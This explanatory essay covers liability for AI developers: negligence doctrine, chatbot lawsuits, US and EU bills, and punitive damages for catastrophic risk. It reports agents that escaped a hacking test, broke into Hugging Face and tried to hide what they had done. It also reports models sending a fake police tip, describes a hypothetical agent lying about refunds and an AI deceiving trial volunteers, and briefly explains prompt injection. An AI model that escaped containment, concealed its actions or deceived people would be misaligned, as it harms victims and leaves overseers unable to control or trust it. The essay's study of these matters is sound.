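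The duty also wouldn't cover every way an agent can cost people money. Suppose the shop's agent malfunctions and offers a $900 laptop for $90, and a customer accepts and sells her old one. Ramakrishnan doubts that existing contract or agency law would make the shop honour the offer, and a mistaken offer isn't a crime or an intentional tort. Courts might have to borrow from contract law as well, and each addition would make the developer's duty less predictable.

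### Letting a jury infer carelessness

The second change concerns proof of breach. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the passer-by doesn't need to find out who was handling it. Barrels rarely fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so a jury may infer carelessness from the accident. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

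Ramakrishnan proposes a similar *behavioural malfunction doctrine* for AI. If a model plainly misbehaves, the claimant could take the case to a jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. A court might define misbehaviour as conduct that would be seriously unlawful for a human or that violates a clear expectation of safety. The jury could still decide for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it took reasonable care.

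This would help the shop's customer a great deal, because the order of events and the bank records would be enough evidence of breach. It would also raise the value of a settlement, since the customer would not have to pay for a search through the developer's files before threatening to go to trial.

The jury's inference is less fair the more often careful developers' agents misbehave too. Suppose 100 developers each have an agent that serves a million customers. Twenty of the developers are careless, and each of their agents defrauds 100 people. The other 80 are careful, and each of their agents defrauds one. Of the 2,080 victims, 2,000 (96%) dealt with a careless developer's agent, so the jury's inference is very likely to be right. But if each careful developer's agent defrauds 25 people, only half of the 4,000 victims dealt with a careless developer's agent, and the inference is as likely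 to be wrong as right.

Nobody knows which of these situations is closer to the truth. A developer could weaken the inference by arguing that rare lies are unavoidable with current methods, but this would again raise the question of whether it should have released the agent at all. The doctrine works best for behaviour that a competent developer can almost always prevent, such as a chatbot urging a teenager towards suicide.

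### The chatbot cases

The leading American cases involve deaths, so the gap for purely financial loss hasn't been an obstacle. In *Garcia*, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases.

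In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT isolated their 16-year-old son Adam from his family and became his "suicide coach". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI disputes causation, saying that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he described having had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. If the case reaches trial, the jury may have to judge how much one of several influences contributed to a death, which is much harder than determining what caused someone to lose a refund.

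A California court has since coordinated *Raine* with other claims against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve cases, with allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Of the eight cases discussed in the plaintiffs' motion, five involve deaths and four rely partly on the rule that breaking a safety law can itself amount to negligence, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Lawyers filed four more suits in October 2026 and expected them to join the group. None of the coordinated cases appears to have reached a verdict yet.

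Other claims involve harm to people who weren't using the chatbot. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. So a developer may dispute duty even when the harm is physical, especially if a criminal directly caused it. In another federal case, over a chatbot's alleged role in two deaths, a judge refused in April 2026 to wait for parallel state court proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

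Courts can also act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May and to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI had already suspended the account, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, so the order mainly stopped the company from restoring it. The court could issue such a quick and precise order only because she knew who threatened her and how.

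### Lawsuits to stop development

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they allegedly weren't. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints also cover the use of children's data and agents that act deceptively against a user's wishes, and that Iowa's has a separate count about testing autonomous agents. Because these suits concern what OpenAI told the public, the states don't have to prove that the company owed each victim a duty of care.

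The eight states want financial penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are "aligned with human values", in the words of Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A judge who granted this order would face the same problem as legislatures. A company that disobeys a court order can be held in contempt, so the order has to make clear what the company must do, and the phrase "human values" doesn't make that clear. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the court in September to bar new models without outside oversight. That request is easier to apply because a judge can check whether an overseer exists. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

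On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices and doesn't ask for damages. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community's health or comfort. They cite cyberattacks by escaped agents and quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

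This approach avoids several problems in the refund case, because the nonprofits don't have to find one victim, trace a loss to one training decision or wait for a catastrophe. But California lets private parties sue under the statute only if they have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, so the companies will probably challenge the nonprofits' right to sue. A judge may also hesitate to decide the future of an industry under a general business law, especially when an order would leave competitors elsewhere free to continue. The suit is new, and the court has not yet ruled.

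### Is the existing common law enough?

Some scholars think judges can handle AI without a new liability regime. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that negligence law can adapt to new problems while holding designers and users responsible for failing to take reasonable care. This view has some historical support. American judges created torts for invasion of privacy and for outrageous conduct that causes emotional distress when the older categories no longer matched what people thought was right. Modern products liability grew partly out of sellers' implied promises about their goods. Judges can also develop the law one case at a time, while a legislature that acted too early might fix the wrong rule in a statute.

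Ramakrishnan shares much of this confidence and presents both changes as modest extensions of existing law. They are modest compared with strict liability for all AI development. But to adopt the new duty, judges would have to depart from a rule about financial loss that is more than a century old, and some would probably leave that to the legislature.

Judges can develop the law only through the cases that reach them. *Garcia* settled before an appeals court could review the ruling that a chatbot is a product, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it. Families who have lost a child have strong reasons to sue, and their lawyers can hope for large damages. A customer who has lost $80 has no such reason to sue and offers a lawyer no such hope, so courts may be slow to decide whether a developer owes anything to the people its AI agents cheat.

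## Who should pay when an AI agent acts on its own?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had reduced its normal restrictions for the test, Virtualization Review (2026) reports. Hugging Face said the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no sign that they had altered anything it publishes. About 1,200 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done, 葉 (2026) reported for the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA.

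Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain agents, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Anthropic's agents had entered other organisations' systems too. A petition to Congress, Resistbot's *Pass Federal AI Liability Law to Hold Companies Accountable for AI Hacks*, puts the number of companies at three and says Anthropic took months to notice, but a petition is not a neutral source.

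An intrusion costs the victim money even if the intruder destroys nothing. Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had reached and secure its systems again. Unless OpenAI agreed to reimburse it, Hugging Face bore that cost itself, because the law leaves a loss with the victim until someone else agrees to pay or a court orders them to.

A court might not order payment. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Gabriel Weil's warning that "no one could be liable under current law" when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. A negligence claim is still possible, with the difficulties already described. Legislators in Washington, New Jersey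 and Brussels have therefore been debating whether to write new liability rules and who should pay under them.

### Who could have prevented the harm?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the Hugging Face intrusion, that was clearly OpenAI, which built the agents, chose the task, relaxed the restrictions and ran the test. Hugging Face could perhaps have had stronger defences, but it didn't know the test was taking place.

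The online shop is a harder case because either the developer or the owner could have prevented the harm. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same agent, and its lies about refunds cost each shop's customers $600 a year, or $6 million in total. The developer could stop the lies with $1 million of extra training a year. Each shop could catch them by checking its own refunds for $400 a year, or $4 million in total. Either precaution would cost less than the harm, but the developer's is much cheaper, so on Calabresi's test the developer should pay.

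The standard reply from economists, which goes back to Ronald Coase, is that the developer would fix the problem whoever was liable at first. If the shops had to pay instead, they would look for a more honest agent, and an extra $100 from each would cover the training. This works only if shops can tell an honest agent from a dishonest one before they buy, and most owners can't. Bargaining can also shift the cost the other way, because a legally liable developer can write a contract that passes it back to the shops. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would void such contracts for frontier developers.

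The answer changes if the owner caused the lie. An owner who tells the agent never to let a refund reduce the month's profit could prevent the harm at no cost by leaving out that instruction. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm writing about a Senate bill on consumers' AI agents, lists other causes. An agent may misread an ambiguous instruction, exceed its authority because of an error, or fall for *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads. In the last case the outsider deserves most of the blame but is often impossible to find, so the practical question is whether the developer or the owner should have guarded against the attack.

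Pearson (2026, *Arizona State Law Journal*) argues that end users of AI should be fully protected from negligence claims because AI models are too complex and unpredictable for them to understand. This is persuasive for someone who uses a well-known assistant for an ordinary purpose, but much less so for a shopkeeper who leaves an agent running after reading 40 complaints about missing refunds. The shopkeeper doesn't need to understand the model to see that customers are being cheated.

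MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes a 2024 case in which a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could book a flight at full price and claim a bereavement discount later. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The Future of Life Institute's bill would write the same principle into law by barring companies from ever using the defence that the model "acted on its own". *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a white paper from Stanford's legal informatics centre that likewise argues that an agent's autonomy alone should not mean that nobody is responsible.

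If several companies share the blame, a legislature must also decide who loses when one of them can't pay. Suppose an agent causes a loss of $100,000, and a court finds the developer 70% responsible and the shop using it 30%, but the shop is bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, the victim gets $70,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole $100,000 from the developer, which then has a $30,000 claim that the shop can't pay. The Future of Life Institute's bill uses joint and several liability, which is better for victims and gives a developer some reason to care which businesses it supplies.

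### Hosted, published and internal models

How much a developer can prevent depends heavily on where the model runs. The developer of a *hosted* model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers reach the model over the internet. The developer can watch for signs of fraud, cut off a customer and replace a faulty model overnight. The shop controls only the instructions it gives the model and the tools it connects. So the developer usually has a better chance than the shop of stopping misbehaviour, and only the developer can see the same lie appearing in hundreds of shops.

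Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of this control, and anyone with the skill can remove the safety training. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban such *open-weight* models. The companies say these models strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to do the opposite, according to 葉.

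The liability bills differ on who is liable after someone changes an open model. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer remains the manufacturer unless a third party alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably". People routinely strip the safety training from open models, so a court could easily find that change foreseeable and hold the original developer liable. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would instead make deployers liable if they substantially modify a system, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

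The first rule gives developers a reason to make safety training harder to remove, or to keep the weights private. The second makes publishing weights less risky for developers, but may leave the victim with only a claim against an anonymous hacker. A sensible compromise might depend on what the modification did. If an open model already cheated customers when its developer released it, a shop that later trained it to write in French should not be liable for the cheating.

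The argument for making the developer pay is strongest for a model that a company uses only internally. Nobody else gives the model instructions, and the victims are strangers who had no chance to refuse the risk or agree on terms. Yet products liability, as noted earlier, may not cover such a model. The Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak wants a European liability act that covers testing and development. That would extend liability to internal models, which may be her reason for wanting it.

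OpenAI's test was itself a safety measure, and a company that has to pay for accidents during such tests may run fewer of them. But it can also respond by building a better test environment. Liability gives the company a reason to compare the two options. Without liability, a weak environment costs the company less than it costs everybody else.

### How the proposals divide responsibility

| | Who could be liable | What triggers liability | Main defences and limits | Remedies | Status in early December 2026 |
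|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Missing safeguards (developer); knowing that an agent will recklessly cause damage (operator) | Reasonable safeguards | Criminal penalties, civil liability | Announced October 1, 2026; not passed |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | Reasonable care is no defence | Damages | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |
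| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | Unsafe design, missing warnings, broken warranties; some claims need no fault | Deployer can seek dismissal if the developer can be sued and can pay | Civil suits by individuals, groups, states and the federal government | Introduced September 2025; not passed |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Developers of AI for licensed professionals, but only in bad cases | Recklessness or wilful misconduct | Safe harbour for ordinary errors | The client can still sue the professional | Introduced June 2025; not passed |
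| A5607 (New Jersey) | Chatbot developers and businesses that provide chatbots | Injury to a user | Reasonable care is no defence | Actual damages, legal fees, $5,000 civil penalties | In an Assembly committee |
| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Providers and users of AI systems | Fault, with help in proving causation | Defendant could rebut the presumption | Damages under national law | Proposed 2022; withdrawn 2025 |
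| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Manufacturers, including software developers, and those who substantially modify a product | A defect that causes harm | Defect that nobody could have discovered; non-commercial open-source software | Compensation for injury and for damage to private property or data | Applies from December 9, 2026 |

The first two proposals respond to the summer's intrusions. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover the companies behind AI agents. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to jail.

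If this had been law in July, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing their ability to do so. The dispute would have been about whether the test environment was a reasonable safeguard, given that the company had relaxed other safeguards.

The weak point of the Hawley–Murphy bill is the criminal part. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and most legal systems are reluctant to imprison people for carelessness unless somebody dies. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley spoke of "reckless design", a higher standard, when he first described the plan. The bill would be easier to defend if it required recklessness for prison and only ordinary carelessness for damages. The bill also wouldn't help the shop's customer, whose agent lied but didn't hack anything.

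Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, so Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents caused its losses. This is close to the strict liability that Weil favours and has the same advantages and drawbacks. How much the draft would help the shop's customer depends on whether the final text covers small financial losses.

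The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin, treats AI systems as products. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists four kinds of claim against developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty, and strict liability.

Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that a claimant could win without identifying a specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Ramakrishnan would let juries draw a similar inference when a model plainly misbehaves. Another provision would let claimants attack a design as "manifestly unreasonable", which the bill doesn't define. Developers probably wouldn't know what the term meant until courts had decided several cases.

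The Act's rule for deployers fits the shop reasonably well. An owner who used the agent as intended would generally not be liable. If a customer sued the owner, the owner could ask to leave the case, provided the developer was available and solvent. Small businesses would like this, and so might customers, who would have a defendant with money. But the rule gives the owner less reason to read complaints, the one precaution an owner can take more easily than a developer.

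### A safe harbour for professional tools

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act instead protects developers. It covers AI systems that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use in their work. If the developer publishes documents explaining how its model works and where it fails, clients can't sue the developer for the model's ordinary errors, though they can still sue the professional. The bill doesn't protect developers who act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct, and it doesn't cover self-driving vehicles, according to NBC News.

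There is a reasonable argument for this. A doctor knows the patient, can order another test before acting on a model's suggestion, and usually carries insurance. Lummis says that professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". The documents would also help doctors choose between models.

The argument is weaker for faults that a professional can't detect. Suppose a model recommends a drug because its training favoured the manufacturer, but gives convincing medical reasons. The doctor can check those reasons but can't tell that the training biased the recommendation. Only the developer can correct the training, and the safe harbour reduces its incentive to do so. The safe harbour also works badly for agents, because the more steps a system takes without supervision, the less chance the professional has to catch a mistake.

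Some state bills also offer safe harbours to companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework, according to MultiState. The incentive this creates depends on what the framework requires. Most such frameworks cover a company's procedures, and a company can follow good procedures and still release an agent that lies.

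### New Jersey's chatbot bill

New Jersey's A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users, even if the provider took all reasonable care. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill covers general-purpose and customer service chatbots as well as the companion chatbots that California and New York have regulated. It also covers businesses that make a chatbot available to others, so the shop's customer might be able to sue both the owner and the developer.

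Users who win could recover legal fees as well as their losses, which might persuade a lawyer to take that customer's $80 claim. A provider could also owe $5,000 each time it breaks one of the bill's specific requirements, many of which concern privacy. It is less clear whether a withheld refund counts as an "injury".

The liability duty protects users, however, and Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents when they attacked it. A5607 might therefore help people who talk to a system, but not strangers. The Hawley–Murphy bill helps the victims of hacking, but it doesn't cover customers whom a chatbot deceives.

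A second New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, four times the penalty in A5607. But it would excuse a company that made reasonable efforts, and because of that defence a careful company may well pay less under A5090 than under A5607.

### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault. But courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

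The EU kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, to products that reach the market after that date. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that still divides American courts. A claimant doesn't have to prove fault, only a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A court will presume the defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or causation that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

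Under the directive, liability largely follows control of the product. A developer remains liable for defects that arise from its own later updates. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself. If several companies are liable, each can owe the victim the full amount. Open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in that product.

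Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a lot for AI, since developers often say they can't predict what a model will do. The defence should fail when the general type of misbehaviour is already familiar, as lying is.

Even so, the directive would help neither of the victims in this section. It compensates people, not companies, which excludes Hugging Face. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work, but not purely financial losses such as the missing $80. The withdrawn directive built on national fault claims, some of which do cover financial loss, so its withdrawal left a gap for people defrauded by an AI agent.

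In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about whether to fill this gap. Van Sparrentak said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative; people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and make the manufacturer pay. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, also reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That is only a partial answer, because the Act sets duties and fines but doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation, and parts of it have not yet taken effect.

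### The case against new liability

American opponents worry most about China. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both said the United States had to stay competitive. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues more broadly that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy.

Liability for harm in the United States would in principle apply to Chinese developers too, and the AI LEAD Act would require foreign providers to register a legal agent there. But an American court can seize OpenAI's assets far more easily than those of a Chinese laboratory whose model weights anyone can download. The burden would therefore fall more heavily on American companies, as opponents fear, though it would be small for companies whose systems rarely cause harm.

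The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be liable for misuse by third parties, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability that might lead to excessive litigation. The exemption for third-party misuse has some merit, as Ramakrishnan's example of the security code showed, but it doesn't apply to the shop or to Hugging Face, because no third party misused anything in those cases.

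The White House opposes new rules but speaks favorably of liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new regulation. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, a White House task force told developers that they must report incidents immediately and repair the harm, but it didn't specify the consequences for failing to do so.

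Bessent's principle is good, but it doesn't describe current law. Existing claims require intent, fault or a kind of damage that courts recognise, and a company can escape liability if any of these is missing. A rule that creators are liable for whatever they build would look much more like Trahan's draft. The administration could answer that judges will adapt the old rules. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, lent support to that view at the September hearing when he praised the common law's flexibility. But he also warned that the need to prove intent could limit hacking prosecutions, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

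Some developers have proposed rules themselves. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). These are significant concessions from companies that would be subject to the rules. But both proposals are aimed at dramatic harms, and neither would give a developer much reason to care about an agent that cheats thousands of people out of small amounts.

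### What happens in January

Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Hawley, Murphy and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs, and Hawley will need a new partner on the AI LEAD Act because Durbin is retiring. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March, faces the same deadline. It would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

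Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. They plan bills on independent testing and consumer protection, and may also clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Trump can veto their bills. Liability may be one of the easier subjects to compromise on, since Hawley already works with Democrats on it and the White House has endorsed the general idea. They would still have to agree on whether a careful developer pays, which is the main difference between the Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act.

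New Jersey could be the first state to pass such a law. A5607 passed its first committee in October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention. It still needs the approval of another committee, both chambers and the governor before the legislative session ends in January 2028. Ross Barnes, who runs a British AI consulting firm, expects other states to copy the first one that passes such a law. Companies would then "build to the strictest standard rather than run fifty versions", Barnes told Giella. Manufacturers of physical goods have often done this, but a chatbot provider can offer different versions of its service in different states at little cost.

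## Can liability deter harms too large for any company to pay for?

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. In the factory example, the developer could pay $10 billion after the fires. If everything it owned were worth only $2 billion, the neighbours could bankrupt it and take that $2 billion, but they would bear the other $8 billion in losses themselves.

Without the extra training and testing, this company has a 1% chance of losing $2 billion, an expected payment of $20 million. With them, the chance is 0.2% and the expected payment is $4 million. The precaution would still prevent $80 million of expected harm, but it would save the company only $16 million in expected payments, so the threat of damages won't lead the company to spend $40 million on it. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof* because it couldn't pay the damages a court might order.

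Strict liability, which kept the agent off the market when the developer could pay in full, also stops discouraging the release. With only $2 billion at stake, the developer would release the agent without the precaution and expect to make $35 million ($55 million in profit minus $20 million in expected damages). Negligence gives the developer a slightly stronger reason to take the precaution, because a careful developer owes nothing under that rule. Taking the precaution would save it the whole $20 million, but the precaution costs twice that.

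### Which developers could pay?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which frontier developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, close to the most insurance any company can buy. Trout works for a firm that insures AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could all pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt and leave victims with only part of what they were owed.

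OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify. Most of their value lay in software, staff and reputation, which are hard to sell after a disaster, so their survival would have depended on investors putting in more money. Trout's figures date from mid-2025, and both companies have grown much larger since, so the same judgment would probably threaten them less today.

Some disasters would bankrupt any of these companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. If an AI system helped someone cause a similar pandemic, even Alphabet could pay only a fraction of the damages. A developer might also expect the government to rescue it because the economy depended on its models, which would further weaken its incentive to prevent such a disaster.

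In the most extreme case, an AI system kills everyone or destroys the legal system, leaving no court to hear a claim. The developer's executives would die too, so they have some reason to be careful. But their own deaths are a tiny part of the harm, and the law can't make them pay for the rest afterwards.

### Charging for disasters that haven't happened

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. Developers would then have a reason to reduce risks for which nobody could ever sue them.

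The scheme needs a threshold between harms that a company can pay for and harms that it can't. In the 2024 AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although the paper had used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that bought more cover. Ordinary damages would cover harms below the threshold, and punitive damages would address the risk of harms above it.

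In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part instead of telling its supervisors. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was aligned, and was lucky that the failure came to light in a drug trial and not in a setting where it could have done more harm.

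A patient in this case would receive punitive damages of

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*).

The terms are:

- *S*: the punitive damages for this plaintiff.
- *N*: the expected harm, from the developer's conduct, that nobody could ever collect. It is the probability of each such catastrophe multiplied by its size, added together.
- *CP*: this plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT*: the total expected harm for which people can collect. Weil treats this as roughly the harm the system has actually done, since the developer would withdraw it once the problem came out.
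- *EP*: the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury, meaning how far that risk falls when the developer takes precautions against the injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *EA*: the average elasticity across all the injuries for which people can collect.

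Suppose the system created a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and the court values each life at $10 million, about the figure US agencies use. Then *N* is $80 billion. If ten patients each lost $2 million, *CT* is $20 million and each patient's share is one tenth. A patient whose injury has average elasticity would receive $8 billion on top of the $2 million. The additional damages for all ten patients would total $80 billion, which equals *N*.

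Because of the elasticities, more of the money goes to victims of the failures that matter most. Suppose the system deceived five of the patients and injured the other five by misreading a dosage chart, an ordinary software fault. Making the system honest would greatly reduce the danger to humanity, but teaching it to read charts would have little effect on that danger. If the elasticities are 0.9 for deception and 0.1 for misreading charts, the average is 0.5, and each deceived patient would get $14.4 billion while each of the others would get $1.6 billion.

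The formula also rewards the right kind of precaution, the kind that reduces the extinction risk. A developer that halved that risk would save $40 billion of the $80 billion, even if it still injured ten patients. If it instead injured only five patients but left the extinction risk unchanged, it would save $10 million in compensation and still owe the full $80 billion.

### Who could estimate the risk?

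The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of *N*. Weil suggests estimating *N* from model tests. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking it, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. The combined results would give a minimum, because there may be routes nobody tested. Experts for each side would argue over the figures, and the jury would choose an amount within the range a reasonable person could have reached before the release. The jury should not raise the estimate merely because the drug trial went wrong, since the developer didn't know that would happen.

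That range could be enormous. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at one in 10 million and another puts it at one in 10,000, *N* is $8 billion by the first estimate and $8 trillion by the second. Tests can narrow the range only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. The value of the loss is also uncertain. Counting $10 million for each life leaves out everyone who would have lived later, but courts usually award less than that for a death.

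Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate, as long as they aren't biased. Developers base their decisions on what they expect to pay, so errors in both directions would cancel out. But bankruptcy limits only the high awards. Suppose a developer has $100 billion, and a jury is equally likely to set *N* at $8 billion or $152 billion, an average of $80 billion. The developer would pay either $8 billion or $100 billion, an average of only $54 billion.

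Even an accurate award may be too large to collect. A developer with $2 billion would lose $2 billion in the drug-trial case, whether *N* was $80 billion or $800 billion. Punitive damages therefore work best against rich companies. Weil would require companies with less money to carry insurance. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a Harvard talk in which Weil still presented punitive damages and required insurance together, along with strict liability.

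Liability also falls short if the smaller harm might not happen at all. Suppose the system had only a 10% chance of injuring any patients. Before the release, the developer would expect to pay a tenth of $80 billion, or $8 billion, because nobody would sue if no patients were injured. To make it expect to pay the full $80 billion, the court would have to charge $800 billion when injuries did occur.

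### Would courts allow such awards?

Current American law would not allow punitive damages this large. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless would owe none. Courts also have no precedent for calculating punitive damages from harm that never happened. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be acceptable, and the patient's $8 billion in punitive damages is 4,000 times the $2 million in compensation. At nine times compensation, the ten patients would receive a total of $180 million in punitive damages, less than a quarter of 1% of *N*.

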